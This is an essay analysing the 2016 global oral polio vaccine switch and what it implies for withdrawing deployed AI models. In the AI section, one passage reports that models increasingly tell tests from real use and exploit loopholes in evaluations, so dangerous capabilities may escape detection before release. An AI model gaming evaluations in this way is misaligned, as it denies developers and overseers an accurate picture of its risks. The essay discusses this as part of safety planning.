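# Retiring a widely used technology everywhere at once: the 2016 oral polio vaccine switch and what it implies for withdrawing AI models

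## The vaccine that was withdrawn, and the ways AI models are deployed

In April and May 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the trivalent oral polio vaccine, which contained weakened poliovirus of types 1, 2 and 3, with a bivalent one that left out type 2. Health officials call this operation the switch, and it was carried out almost on schedule. Yet paralysis caused by type 2 virus descended from the vaccine rose about tenfold over the next eight years, and Molodecky and Sutter called the switch a failure in *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (2024).

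Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also withdraw products that people still use, and one day they may have to withdraw a model everywhere because it is dangerous. The switch is a well-documented attempt at a withdrawal on that scale. But a virus differs from a computer file in ways that may matter a great deal, so each lesson drawn from the analogy needs testing before anyone relies on it.

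### Two vaccines against three viruses

Polio is a contagious disease that mainly affects children under five. The virus multiplies in the gut, leaves the body in faeces and enters the next child by mouth, most easily where water and sanitation are poor. According to *Polio vaccines* (2022), a World Health Organization (WHO) position paper, 72% of infections in susceptible people cause no symptoms, and usually fewer than 1% cause paralysis. Molodecky and Sutter put the risk of paralysis at about 1 in 200 infections for type 1 and 1 in 2,000 for type 2. One child paralysed by type 2 therefore suggests roughly 2,000 infections, nearly all of them unnoticed.

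Immunity to one type of poliovirus gives no protection against the other two. A vaccine has to contain each type separately, so a manufacturer can take one out.

Jonas Salk developed the injected vaccine in 1955 from killed virus of all three types. It produces antibodies in the blood that keep the virus from reaching the nervous system. Killed virus cannot multiply, so the vaccine cannot paralyse anyone or start an outbreak. But it produces very little immunity in the gut, so a vaccinated child who swallows poliovirus can still carry it and pass it on. The standard example is Israel, which had stopped using the oral vaccine in 2004. *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015) reports that sewage samples there repeatedly contained wild type 1 virus, although most people had received the injected vaccine.

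Albert Sabin made the oral vaccine from live virus, weakened by growing it repeatedly in animal cells. A dose is two drops in the mouth. The weakened virus infects the gut much as wild virus would, and the infection produces immunity in the gut that limits later infection and spread. The vaccinated child also sheds vaccine virus in faeces for four to six weeks. Other people in the household catch it, and some become immune without having had a dose, which health workers call passive immunisation. *The final stages of the global eradication of poliomyelitis* (Grassly, 2013) describes an Indian trial in which between 5% and 17% of infants developed antibodies within 60 days of birth to poliovirus types that their own vaccine did not contain.

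The oral vaccine was the easy choice for poor countries. It costs 15 to 20 US cents and needs neither sterile needles nor a health professional, according to *Oral Polio Vaccine (OPV)*, a page by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI). The injected vaccine costs over five times as much and needs both, according to GPEI's *Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine*. WHO added the oral vaccine to its childhood immunization programme for low-income countries in 1974.

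GPEI began in 1988, when polio was paralysing more than 350,000 people a year in about 125 countries. That year the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, resolved to eradicate the disease by 2000. The founding partners were WHO, Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the UN children's fund, UNICEF, according to *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* (Modlin, Bandyopadhyay and Sutter, 2021). The Gates Foundation and Gavi, which helps poorer countries pay for vaccines, joined later. GPEI missed that deadline, but by the end of 2021 reported paralysis from wild virus had fallen by more than 99.9%, mainly because of the oral vaccine.

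### How the live vaccine can cause polio

The oral vaccine does two kinds of harm, and both begin when the vaccine virus loses some of the mutations that keep it from attacking nerves. Sabin's strains have only a few of these protective mutations. They routinely lose some of them soon after vaccination, as the virus multiplies in the gut, mutates, and swaps genetic material with other strains. The review *Immunodeficiency-Related Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus (iVDPV) Infections* cites studies in which up to 75% of infants who received the type 2 strain shed virus that could once again damage nerves. Almost none of those infants were harmed, because antibodies usually build up before the virus reaches the spinal cord.

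Occasionally the vaccine virus paralyses the vaccinated child, or someone who caught the virus from that child. This is called vaccine-associated paralysis. Doctors cannot distinguish it from ordinary polio, but it does not lead to further cases. Grassly gives a rate of about one case per 750,000 first doses of trivalent vaccine.

Estimates of the yearly toll before 2016 differ, but a few hundred children is a fair reading of all of them. Molodecky and Sutter give about 200 to 400 cases and Modlin and colleagues 250 to 500, while the review *Advances and challenges in poliomyelitis vaccines* cites 498 worldwide (range 255 to 1,018), or 399 counting only countries that use the oral vaccine. Disagreement on this scale is unsurprising because researchers generally reach such totals by multiplying an estimated risk per million births by the number of births.

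The second harm is a polio outbreak caused by the vaccine virus. Where nearly all children are immune, the virus that vaccinated children shed dies out because it has nobody new to infect. In Cuba and Mexico, it disappeared from stool and sewage samples within four to five months of a mass campaign. Where vaccinators have missed many children, the virus can pass from one unvaccinated child to the next. After about 12 to 18 months of this, according to GPEI's *Variant Poliovirus (cVDPV)*, it can have changed enough to paralyse just as wild virus does. It is then called a circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus.

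Laboratories can tell how long such a virus has been circulating by how much it differs from Sabin's original strain, because one region of its genome changes by roughly 1% a year. For type 2, a difference of more than 0.6% in that region marks a virus as vaccine-derived. Genetic analysis of this kind revealed the first recognised outbreak, which occurred in Haiti and the Dominican Republic in 2000 and came from the type 1 strain. Until then the danger had been theoretical. It turned out to be as serious as wild polio. In a large Nigerian outbreak, vaccine-derived type 2 virus caused disease at a rate similar to that of the wild strains spreading in the same area.

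Outbreaks are rare per dose, at about one for every 500 million people vaccinated, according to Blake, Pons-Salort and colleagues (2018) in *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine*. But GPEI's campaigns reached billions of children, and the outbreaks start where health services are least able to stop them.

The oral vaccine's great strength and its worst fault thus both come from its live virus, which spreads between children. In a village with high coverage, this spread protects the few children whom vaccinators missed, but where coverage is low, it can end in paralysis. Because the injected vaccine does so little in the gut, health workers fight an outbreak with more live vaccine. If that campaign also misses many children, it may start the next outbreak, a process epidemiologists call seeding.

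### Why type 2 went first

Wild type 2 was the first of the three types to disappear, partly because Sabin's type 2 vaccine strain outgrows the other two in the gut. In a review of 32 studies from lower-income countries, which Grassly cites, 27% of children still lacked antibodies to type 1 after three doses of trivalent vaccine, 30% lacked them to type 3, and 10% lacked them to type 2.

The last known case of wild, or naturally occurring, type 2 polio was in Aligarh, northern India, in October 1999. On 20 September 2015 the Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication, an independent panel, declared wild type 2 eradicated worldwide. By then, accredited laboratories had tested nearly two million samples since the 1999 case without finding it, according to the commission's report (GPEI, 2015).

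That left the vaccine as the only source of type 2 paralysis. The type 2 component caused more than 90% of vaccine-derived outbreaks and up to 38% of vaccine-associated paralysis, according to GPEI's *Global eradication of wild poliovirus type 2 declared* (2015). *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* attributes to type 2 over 97% of the 686 paralysis cases that vaccine-derived outbreaks had caused since 2006. Children were taking a small risk to be protected against a virus that survived only because people kept giving the vaccine.

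Removing the type 2 strain also made the vaccine better at immunizing children against types 1 and 3, the wild viruses that GPEI still had to eradicate. The type 2 strain had interfered with the other two. Modlin and colleagues report that in an Indian trial, two doses of bivalent vaccine produced antibodies to type 1 in 86% of infants and to type 3 in 74%, compared with 63% and 52% for the trivalent vaccine.

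Experts at a WHO consultation agreed in 2003 that all oral vaccination would have to end once wild polio was gone. In 2011 GPEI proposed withdrawing the oral vaccine one type at a time, starting with type 2. The Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization (SAGE), the independent body that advises WHO on vaccines, recommended in 2012 that every country add at least one dose of the injected vaccine as a precaution. In April 2015 it told countries to plan firmly for withdrawing type 2 in April 2016.

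The case for removing type 2 was strong, but the 90% figure partly reflects GPEI's earlier choice of vaccines. Type 2 dominated the outbreaks partly because its vaccine strain is the fittest of the three. Grassly points out that GPEI had also been running many of its campaigns since 2005 with vaccines that contained only type 1, only type 3 or both. Those campaigns left gaps in immunity to type 2, which allowed vaccine-derived type 2 virus to spread. The outbreak record therefore supported removing type 2, but it also showed on a small scale what could happen afterwards.

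Withdrawal would open the same gap in immunity everywhere. Children born after the switch would not receive live type 2 vaccine or gain immunity from vaccine virus spread by their neighbours. One injected dose at 14 weeks produces antibodies to type 2 in about 65% to 70% of infants and does little to stop them passing the virus on. Any type 2 virus that outlived the switch would meet more susceptible children every year. GPEI expected the burden of disease from type 2 vaccine virus to fall to zero. That would happen only if little virus survived and health workers quickly eliminated what remained, while older children were still immune. Molodecky and Sutter write that everyone involved understood that the first two years were critical.

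### Three ways to put an AI model to use

This section concerns general-purpose AI models, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models able to perform a wide variety of tasks, such as producing text, images or computer code. A developer trains such a model on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file and sufficiently powerful computers can run the model. A copy works exactly as well as the original. Unlike a vaccine virus, the file does not multiply or mutate by itself. A person or a program has to copy it, and it changes only if someone trains it further.

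Who can withdraw the model depends largely on who holds that file. With a *hosted* model, the developer keeps the file or lets a cloud company keep it, and users send requests over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT works this way. Users receive answers but never the weights, so the developer can end everyone's access by shutting down the service.

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models. People download them, run them on their own machines, retrain them for their own purposes and share the results. The developer can take down its download page, but every copy already made keeps working.

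The third way is to build a model into something else, such as a phone, a car, a hospital's record system or a company's customer-service line. Some of these products send requests to a hosted model, and they break or need a replacement when that model is withdrawn. Others contain their own copy of the weights and keep working. An old model still in use inside a product or an institution is a *legacy deployment*, and often no one has a current list of where such models are. The three ways overlap, since a manufacturer may build an open-weight model into its product, and a cloud company may host one.

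Developers of hosted models have standard terms for withdrawal. *Deprecation* is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn. The model stays available for a notice period, while customers move their software to another model and check that everything works. *Retirement* is the day the model becomes unavailable. These terms fit open-weight models badly, because a developer can announce that it no longer supports or recommends a model but can't shut down the copies other people hold.

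Companies retire most AI models because of cost. An old model ties up computers that a newer one could use, and fewer customers want it each month. If a few customers need another half-year, the delay does little harm beyond the expense. But when a company retires a model for safety, the danger lasts as long as anyone can still run it, and the last few users may be those who want to misuse it.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to take seriously the possibility that a developer will release a model and only later find it too dangerous to keep. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before release. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons.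 If someone then found a way around those safeguards, the developer of a hosted model could first try a better filter or limit access to vetted customers, and retire the model if those measures failed. The developer of an open-weight model could not impose a filter or limit access, because it does not control how others run the model or who uses it.

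## Deciding whether everyone must stop at the same time

Health ministries normally replace a vaccine at their own pace, using up the old stock and bringing in the new product gradually, without coordinating with neighboring countries. For the switch, GPEI asked 155 countries and territories to coordinate their timing because live vaccine virus can cross borders.

### How one country's vaccine could endanger another

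Once a country stops giving live type 2 vaccine, the number of children without gut immunity to type 2 grows every month. If a neighbouring country still uses the vaccine, travellers can carry live virus from vaccinated children there across the border, where it may start an outbreak. This endangers the country that stopped first, while the one that kept vaccinating is still protected.

The risk each country runs by stopping depends on what the others do, so governments have a reason to wait for each other. Barrett's *Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* therefore treats the decision as a problem in game theory and works out when stopping everywhere would be an equilibrium, meaning that no country would do better by changing course alone. Agreeing on a date in advance is one way for governments to assure each other that they will all stop.

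Countries could stop smallpox vaccination at different times because the vaccine virus rarely passes from person to person. Each could stop as soon as its risk of importing smallpox was negligible. Kew and colleagues (2005) contrasted this with polio in a review of six possible ways to end the polio programme, which ranged from using the oral vaccine indefinitely to developing new strains. They granted that stopping country by country would let each government set its own policy, but they judged the risk unacceptable because people carrying vaccine virus could reintroduce it to places that had stopped. They wanted all countries to stop within a few weeks of each other. According to *OPV cessation* (Aylward, Sutter and Heymann, 2005), GPEI was already planning a synchronized stop.

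Kew and colleagues' example was the 2000 outbreak in Haiti and the Dominican Republic. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither country had stopped vaccinating while the other continued. Even in 2018, Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson, in *Planning for globally coordinated cessation of bivalent oral poliovirus vaccine*, knew of few documented cases of vaccine virus travelling a long way and then causing an outbreak. Estimating how large the cross-border risk was, and how quickly it would grow, therefore required a model.

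### What the modellers assumed and found

Much of the modelling came from Kid Risk, a research organisation in Florida. According to *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019*, its work helped GPEI establish a global agreement in 2008 to coordinate the end of oral vaccination after wild polio is eradicated. In *Modeling the Dynamics of Oral Poliovirus Vaccine Cessation*, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2014) simulated what happens inside a population that stops using the oral vaccine. They concluded that where routine vaccination is weak, the best protection is to continue intense vaccination campaigns until the day it stops. They left the spread of virus to other populations for later work.

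Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson (2016), in *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation*, took up part of that question. They divided the world into 710 populations of about ten million people each and examined the 520 that had relied on the oral vaccine alone. For each one they calculated the net reproduction number, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes:

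net reproduction number = basic reproduction number × (1 − share of people effectively immune to transmission)

The basic reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. The net reproduction number is the same average given the population's actual immunity. If the basic number is 10, the net number falls to 1 when 90% of people are immune, and if the basic number is 5, this happens at 80%. An imported virus can establish itself only if the net number is above 1, and otherwise dies out.

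The result also depends on how far the virus has already changed. The researchers divided the path from vaccine strain to fully dangerous virus into 20 stages, numbered 0 to 19. With each stage, the virus spreads more easily and paralyses more often. They then asked how long after the switch an imported virus could begin to spread in the most vulnerable of the 520 populations.

| Imported type 2 virus | If countries ran extra trivalent campaigns first | If they did not |
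|---|---|---|
| Unchanged vaccine strain (stage 0) | More than a year | About a year or more |
| Partly changed virus (stage 10) | Well over 6 months | Less than 100 days |
| Fully changed virus (stage 19) | About 50 days | Already possible on the day of the switch |

The researchers also simulated pairs of neighbours that stopped at different times. In a setting like northern India, one population stopped about 270 days before the other. For roughly 250 days, the late population still had viruses that had died out in the early one. Those viruses could have spread in the early population only during the last 100 days, when they were so rare that the model produced no exports. In a setting like northern Pakistan and Afghanistan, the late population carried dangerous virus for a long time, but it had vaccinated so few children that it later had an outbreak of its own. For gaps of less than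 a year, the researchers found high vulnerability to imports only where one of the two neighbours was already likely to have its own outbreak.

These results suggest that countries had to stop within months of each other, but not all at once, and that it was more important to build up immunity and end existing outbreaks first. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues still advised every country to keep to the common date, because this removed a risk they could not measure well.

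Their reassuring conclusion depended on optimistic assumptions, including that countries would run the extra campaigns and add the injected vaccine on time. They left out chance events and did not model in detail how much traffic crosses each border. They also excluded leftover trivalent vaccine and any live type 2 vaccine that health workers might use against outbreaks.

Some countries did not run the extra campaigns. In *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017) compared the model with events about six months after the switch. As the model had predicted, type 2 virus seemed to be dying out where campaigns had been intense and was still circulating where they had not, though the authors thought it was too early to be sure.

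The decision to exempt outbreak vaccine from the withdrawal mattered more. Once health workers began using live type 2 vaccine to fight outbreaks, some countries were again releasing type 2 virus next to neighbours that had stopped using the vaccine. Molodecky and Sutter describe one lineage that began with this vaccine in Nigeria in July 2020 and has since caused more than 760 cases of paralysis in 15 countries. The export argument was therefore right that the virus can spread among children without immunity and paralyse them. A common stopping date could not prevent this because countries were still using live type 2 vaccine against outbreaks.

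### Two weeks in April

GPEI set a window from 17 April to 1 May 2016. Each country chose one day within it when all its vaccine stores and clinics were supposed to change over. *Implementing the Synchronized Global Switch from Trivalent to Bivalent Oral Polio Vaccines* (Ramirez Gonzalez, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) reports that GPEI preferred a window to a single date because it let countries adjust their procedures and set targets they could meet. The model suggests that this flexibility added little risk. If countries had run their campaigns, even a fully changed virus would have needed 50 days to establish itself in the most vulnerable population, far longer than the two-week window.

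April suited the plan because poliovirus spreads least in tropical countries at that time of year. In the simulated population resembling northern India, transmission peaks around the end of June, so postponing the stop by two months would have moved it from the low season to the high season. If GPEI had not met its conditions for going ahead, it would have waited until at least April 2017.

Almost every country stopped within the window. Indonesia, Rwanda and Ghana stopped a few days early for logistical reasons. Farrell, Hampton and colleagues (2017) add that Israel, Malaysia and Poland had stopped using trivalent vaccine beforehand (*Monitoring and Validation of the Global Replacement of tOPV with bOPV*). By 2 May, 149 of the 155 countries and territories had reported stopping. Egypt was the last to stop, on 12 May, eleven days after the deadline. None of these gaps was long enough to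 matter much when measured against the model.

Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues found one earlier case in which every clinic in a country changed vaccines on the same day. In 2010 the United States replaced a pneumococcal vaccine that covered 7 strains of the bacterium with one that covered 13. One company made both vaccines. It monitored every refrigerated store that held them, bought back all the old vaccine, and sent thousands of sales representatives to check stocks at clinics. Clinics had no financial reason to keep using the old vaccine, and the company could see where it was.

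For the polio switch, GPEI had to work with several manufacturers and 155 separate health authorities, and nobody paid countries for the trivalent vaccine they threw away. Countries also had to switch on the common date even if they were not ready. The injected vaccine was scarce in April 2016, which led to some discussion of postponing national dates. A ministry that was not ready could have waited in an ordinary replacement, but here virus from its vaccine could have spread to neighbours that had already switched.

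### The case for going region by region

For the next withdrawal, which will remove types 1 and 3, Molodecky and Sutter suggest that GPEI consider giving up the common date. WHO's European, American and Western Pacific regions would stop first, because they count as low-risk. South-East Asia would follow, then the Eastern Mediterranean and Africa. Molodecky and Sutter hope to limit the risk at each step and to learn from the early steps. In 2005, Sutter and two co-authors had described the plan for a synchronized stop.

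In 2018, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues ran their model again for types 1 and 3 and reached the opposite conclusion, recommending that countries stop within a window similar to that of 2016. The unchanged type 1 strain spreads less easily than type 2, and none of the model's 520 populations became vulnerable to it within two years. But the populations became vulnerable to partly changed type 1 virus somewhat sooner than to partly changed type 2. The researchers warned that gaps of several months or more would raise the risk of countries exporting the virus and complicate the vaccine supply. They also suspected that most countries would refuse to stop before the rest.

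The regional order partly addresses this objection. In the 2018 analysis, stopping early was most dangerous in tropical countries with poor sanitation, and most of those countries would stop last. Countries with good sanitation and high coverage with the injected vaccine can probably tolerate imported vaccine virus. The best evidence comes from Israel, where vaccine virus very likely entered repeatedly because bordering countries kept using the oral vaccine after Israel stopped. Yet the laboratories that detected wild type 1 virus there found no widespread circulation of virus descended from the vaccine.

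WHO regions are a crude guide to risk, however. The American region includes Haiti and the Western Pacific includes the Philippines, and both countries had vaccine-derived outbreaks before 2005. Since the switch, type 2 outbreaks have also occurred in the Philippines, Malaysia, Ukraine and Tajikistan, all in regions that would stop first. The second step looks riskier still, because India would stop while Pakistan and Afghanistan, which belong to the Eastern Mediterranean region, continued to use live vaccine. Northern India is among the places where poliovirus spreads most easily in the model.

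Learning from an early region also conflicts with safety, because GPEI would have to wait long enough for things to go wrong there. Patel and Cochi (2017), in *Addressing the Challenges and Opportunities of the Polio Endgame*, reported modelling in which the risk of outbreaks rose over the first one to two years. After the actual switch, the first two years looked promising, with only four infected countries. Yearly cases then rose sharply between the third and fourth years, from 84 in 7 countries to 544 in 21. Molodecky and Sutter want to wait until the end of the second year before calling the next withdrawal a success or failure. Pausing that long between regions would far exceed the margin of several months that the modellers relied on.

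Two years without outbreaks in Europe would reveal little about Nigeria or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The regions that stopped first could test how to collect old vaccine and check that it was gone, but they would give GPEI little practice at ending large outbreaks where health services are weak. Changing the order of withdrawal would therefore not fix the outbreak response, and the evaluators name the failure to end outbreaks as the main reason the switch failed. They list ten other contributing factors, none of which is a country stopping late.

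The proposal becomes safer if GPEI first meets another of the evaluators' conditions, that no vaccine-derived outbreak of any type persists anywhere. The regions still using the vaccine would then have much less vaccine-derived virus to export. Even so, the evidence favours a narrower version, in which countries that can withstand imported virus stop when they like and all the high-risk countries stop together. A common date would not be enough for the high-risk countries. According to *Increasing Population Immunity Prior to Globally-Coordinated Cessation of Bivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine* (Badizadegan, Wassilak and colleagues, 2024), earlier modelling suggested that even a coordinated stop in 2027 would probably increase outbreaks if countries did not run preventive campaigns first.

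GPEI had already found another way to stagger the work, by removing one virus type at a time. Kew and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that dropping type 2 first would test the strategy of coordinated stopping. Every country would stop using type 2 at once, so none would export type 2 vaccine virus to the others. Type 2 also paralyses about a tenth as many of the people it infects as type 1 does, so mistakes in withdrawing it would do less harm. The drawback was that the test itself involved 155 countries.

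For other products too, a common withdrawal date is worth the trouble when one user's continued use harms people who have already stopped, as with live polio vaccine. When continued use doesn't harm them, as with the smallpox vaccine, users can stop one by one, and later ones can avoid the mistakes of earlier ones. A synchronized withdrawal gives up that chance to learn. By the time it was clear that GPEI had failed to end the outbreaks in Nigeria and Congo, every country had stopped, and in all of them a large group of children was growing up without gut immunity to type 2.

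## Setting the conditions for going ahead

Because no trial run was possible, GPEI had to decide beforehand what would count as ready and what to do if the world was not ready in time. Its plan for 2013 to 2018 set the main conditions, and SAGE clarified some of them in October 2014.

### What had to be in place

Two conditions together would trigger the switch. An independent commission had to confirm that wild type 2 virus was gone, and health workers had to end every persistent type 2 outbreak. An outbreak counted as persistent if the same lineage of vaccine-derived virus had circulated for at least six months. The other conditions concerned vaccine supplies, surveillance and outbreak response. Molodecky and Sutter compared each condition with what GPEI had achieved.

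| Condition | Standard | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Resolution by the certification commission | Resolution in September 2015 | Met |
| No persistent type 2 outbreaks | None before the switch | Outbreak in Borno, Nigeria, reported on 28 April 2016 | Not met |
| Reserve of outbreak vaccine | 750 million doses | 519 million doses, 100 million of them in vials | Not met |
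| Outbreak response | Written procedures and a credible organisation | Too little vaccine for the planned campaigns | Not met |
| Surveillance | Among other things, over 90% of outbreaks found while the virus differs by less than 1% from the vaccine strain | Seven undetected outbreaks at the time of the switch | Not met |
| International reporting of type 2 virus | Mandatory for all type 2 viruses | In force | Met |
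| Supply of bivalent vaccine | No shortages | No shortages | Met |
| Licences for bivalent vaccine | Approval for routine use in all countries | Approval everywhere, in some cases by emergency procedure | Met |
| Affordable injected vaccine | Support for Gavi countries and some middle-income ones | Support for 73 Gavi countries and nine others | Met |
| Injected vaccine in use | At least one dose in every country's schedule | 49 countries without it | Not met |
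| Containment of type 2 virus | Inventories complete in all countries | Large quantities of vaccine still in storage | Not met |
| Routine vaccination | Coverage up 10% a year in the ten highest-risk countries | Target missed | Not met |

Where the plan gave no standard, Molodecky and Sutter proposed one and asked a board of polio experts to endorse it. Some of the standards GPEI failed therefore did not exist in 2016, but the results still follow a clear pattern. GPEI met the conditions for exchanging one vaccine for another, such as licences, funding and a steady supply of the replacement, but missed nearly all the conditions that would have limited the damage if type 2 virus survived. This helps explain why the switch failed even though it ran on schedule.

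### The rule for postponing

Ramirez Gonzalez and colleagues describe only one condition that had a fixed consequence if it was missed. GPEI would make the switch in April 2016 unless laboratories detected a persistent type 2 outbreak in the six months before September 2015, in which case it would delay the switch until at least April 2017. A persistent outbreak is one that health workers know about but have failed to end. GPEI took such an outbreak as a sign that local immunity was already too low to risk reducing it further.

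The rule required a decision in October 2015, which GPEI first thought would leave countries enough time to prepare. Countries and manufacturers then explained that they needed at least a year. So in April 2015, six months before it could know whether the condition had been met, SAGE told governments to plan firmly for a switch in April 2016. It added that it would consider a delay only if it judged the risk of continued spread to be high in October. This replaced a fixed test with a judgement, which SAGE would have to make while 155 countries and territories were already preparing.

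The evidence in April 2015 was mixed. According to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine*, persistent type 2 virus had paralysed no one since December 2014, but laboratories still found it in sewage collected in Nigeria on 4 March and in Pakistan on 28 March, about the start of the six-month window. SAGE considered elimination on track, and in October it confirmed the switch.

Nobody had decided how an outbreak discovered after October would affect the switch. On 28 April 2016, eleven days after countries began changing vaccines, an outbreak was discovered in Borno, Nigeria.

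Molodecky and Sutter call this condition "largely met" in their main text, because health workers had ended three of the four outbreaks detected since March 2015 before the switch and ended the fourth, in Borno, soon after it. In their annex they write "not met", because of Borno. "Largely met" fits the test that GPEI had set, which concerned outbreaks known by September 2015, but "not met" better fits the purpose of the test, since vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still spreading when countries stopped vaccinating against it with live vaccine.

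### Outbreaks nobody had found

The virus was also spreading outside Borno. At one point in their annex, Molodecky and Sutter count seven silent outbreaks, but they list only six. They estimate the outbreaks' starting dates from the number of mutations in the virus.

| Country | Estimated start | First detected |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | March 2014 | June 2019 |
| Somalia | September 2014 | October 2017 |
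| Syria | May 2015 | March 2017 |
| Nigeria | November 2015 | October 2016 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | November 2015 | February 2017 |
| Pakistan | December 2015 | October 2016 |

The outbreaks in the Philippines, Somalia and Syria were old enough to count as persistent by the time of the switch, but surveillance had missed them. Because type 2 poliovirus paralyses so few of the people it infects, a small outbreak can go unnoticed for years. The reliability of a finding of "no persistent outbreaks" therefore depended on the quality of surveillance, which was itself a condition GPEI had not met.

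Better surveillance could not have alerted SAGE to the other three outbreaks before its decision, because they began afterwards. Molodecky and Sutter note that even if laboratories had found them before the switch, they might not have qualified as persistent. Yet the outbreaks in Nigeria and Congo set off many of those that followed. The six-month threshold was a reasonable way to identify places where health workers were failing, but it did not reliably show that the virus was gone.

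### Immunity gaps behind the averages

Another condition was high immunity to type 2 in every area. Nobody had specified how high, and the evaluators did not judge in their annex whether the condition was met. In early 2015, researchers estimated immunity from the vaccination histories of children whose paralysis had causes other than polio. GPEI used the estimates to decide how many extra trivalent campaigns each country needed. According to Molodecky and Sutter, the national estimates were too high, and nobody examined the local ones closely enough.

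Suppose that nine-tenths of a country's children live in districts where 95% are immune to transmission, and the rest live where only 50% are. The national average is 90.5%. If each infected person would infect ten others in a population without immunity, then at the average level of immunity each infection would lead to only 0.95 new ones, and an outbreak would die out. But in the districts with 50% immunity, each infection would lead to five new ones, and an outbreak would grow.

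Most countries ran extra national campaigns in the year before the switch, but gaps remained in some of the riskiest places. Congo went nearly a year without a trivalent campaign, then held two in March and April 2016. Molodecky and Sutter say this rush to meet the requirements left immunity too low and seeded new outbreaks. Their explanation only partly fits the dates, since they estimate that Congo's silent outbreak began in November 2015, four months before the first of these campaigns. The long gap beforehand may have done as much harm as the rush. For the next withdrawal, they advise spreading the campaigns over the preceding year and setting a required level of immunity for small areas as well as whole countries.

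### Half the injected vaccine

In 2013, 126 countries were using only the oral vaccine, and GPEI wanted all of them to add an injected dose by the end of 2015. *A Supply and Demand Management Perspective on the Accelerated Global Introductions* (Lewis, Ottosen and colleagues, 2017) describes how UNICEF tried to buy enough injected vaccine. World production would have to rise from about 80 million doses in 2013 to about 190 million in 2016.

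GPEI and the manufacturers worried mainly, and with good reason, that countries would be slow to use the vaccine. In 2012 UNICEF had sought up to 23 million doses for campaigns but ordered only 300,000. New vaccines also usually spread slowly among poorer countries. Even pneumococcal vaccine, which was introduced faster than any other vaccine Gavi supported, took six to seven years to reach 55 of 73 countries.

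In February 2014 UNICEF awarded contracts to two manufacturers for 441 million doses of injected vaccine through 2018, more than its forecast of 404 million. It left part of the 2018 demand open to encourage other companies to enter the market. All 126 countries committed to the vaccine, but the manufacturers could not expand production as fast as they had promised. Equipment broke down, production stopped unexpectedly, and neither company had stocks to cover the gaps. GPEI also decided to use the vaccine in campaigns. The forecast had not included this use, which took 15% of the supply available through 2016.

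Molodecky and Sutter report that by the time of the switch, GPEI had secured 233 million doses and was 208 million short. Lewis and colleagues put the shortfall at 216 million by September 2016. Both figures cover the period to 2018.

GPEI had known since autumn 2014 that it would have to ration the vaccine. It gave priority to countries with wild polio or a record of type 2 outbreaks and poor coverage, and made the others wait. Health officials also found ways to stretch the supply. A rule change let clinics keep an opened vial for 28 days instead of six hours, which in theory cut the share wasted from ten-dose vials from 50% to 20%. Two injections into the skin, each with a fifth of the normal dose, produced more immunity than one full dose. India and Sri Lanka adopted this method, but elsewhere it required new training and using the vaccine outside its licence.

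Twenty countries had to postpone the injected vaccine, and others ran out of it. Molodecky and Sutter list 16 countries with stockouts in their text but 29 in their annex. Angola and Ghana were among the countries that had to wait. Neither had a history of type 2 outbreaks, but they lie close to Congo and Nigeria. Angola later had 141 cases of paralysis in less than a year, and Ghana had 33.

GPEI's *Trigger, Prerequisites, Readiness, & Other Important Considerations*, an earlier version of the evaluators' annex, marks the shortage of injected vaccine as one of three problems "KEY to overall failure", along with weak outbreak response and leftover trivalent vaccine. The final version omits these labels, and the evaluators treat the shortage as a contributing factor. That seems right, because injected vaccine does little to stop the virus spreading. In Egypt, where more than 95% of children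 receive their routine vaccines, type 2 virus circulated for about two years from 2020 without paralysing anyone. More injected vaccine would probably have prevented many cases in Angola and Ghana, but it would not have ended the outbreaks.

### A reserve sized for three outbreaks

Health workers needed live type 2 vaccine to end outbreaks. GPEI originally planned a reserve of 750 million doses, but in the two to three years before the switch it decided that 519 million would be enough. It met this revised target but missed the original one, which the evaluators used. Only 100 million doses were in vials. The rest was bulk vaccine that manufacturers still had to package.

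The reserve of 519 million doses was based on a forecast of three outbreaks in the first year and fewer in each later year. The procedures written before the switch called for at least five campaigns per outbreak, each reaching at least two million people, so the smallest permitted response would use about ten million doses. The reserve appeared generous, since it could have covered about fifty outbreaks at that minimum.

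The forecast of how many outbreaks would arise from vaccine used before the switch was close. But the planners wrongly assumed that health workers would end each outbreak quickly and that the outbreak vaccine would not seed new ones. An outbreak that continues for years can use more vaccine than dozens that each end after five campaigns, and GPEI was soon running short of vaccine.

GPEI could not easily buy more type 2 vaccine for its reserve. Manufacturers had stopped producing the bulk vaccine, and another condition required laboratories and factories to contain type 2 virus. This made sense if type 2 was about to disappear, since a leak from a factory could start an outbreak, but it meant that GPEI had to get the size of the reserve right the first time. Molodecky and Sutter want manufacturers to continue production for more than five years after the next withdrawal, with that period restarting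 after each outbreak.

### Whether GPEI should have waited

Delaying the switch from trivalent vaccine by a year might have meant 125 to 200 more paralysed children, as well as weaker protection against types 1 and 3. Type 2 accounted for at most 38% of the 200 to 400 yearly cases of vaccine-associated paralysis, or about 75 to 150. Vaccine-derived type 2 outbreaks added about 50 a year, judging by the 318 cases that Molodecky and Sutter count from January 2010 to April 2016.

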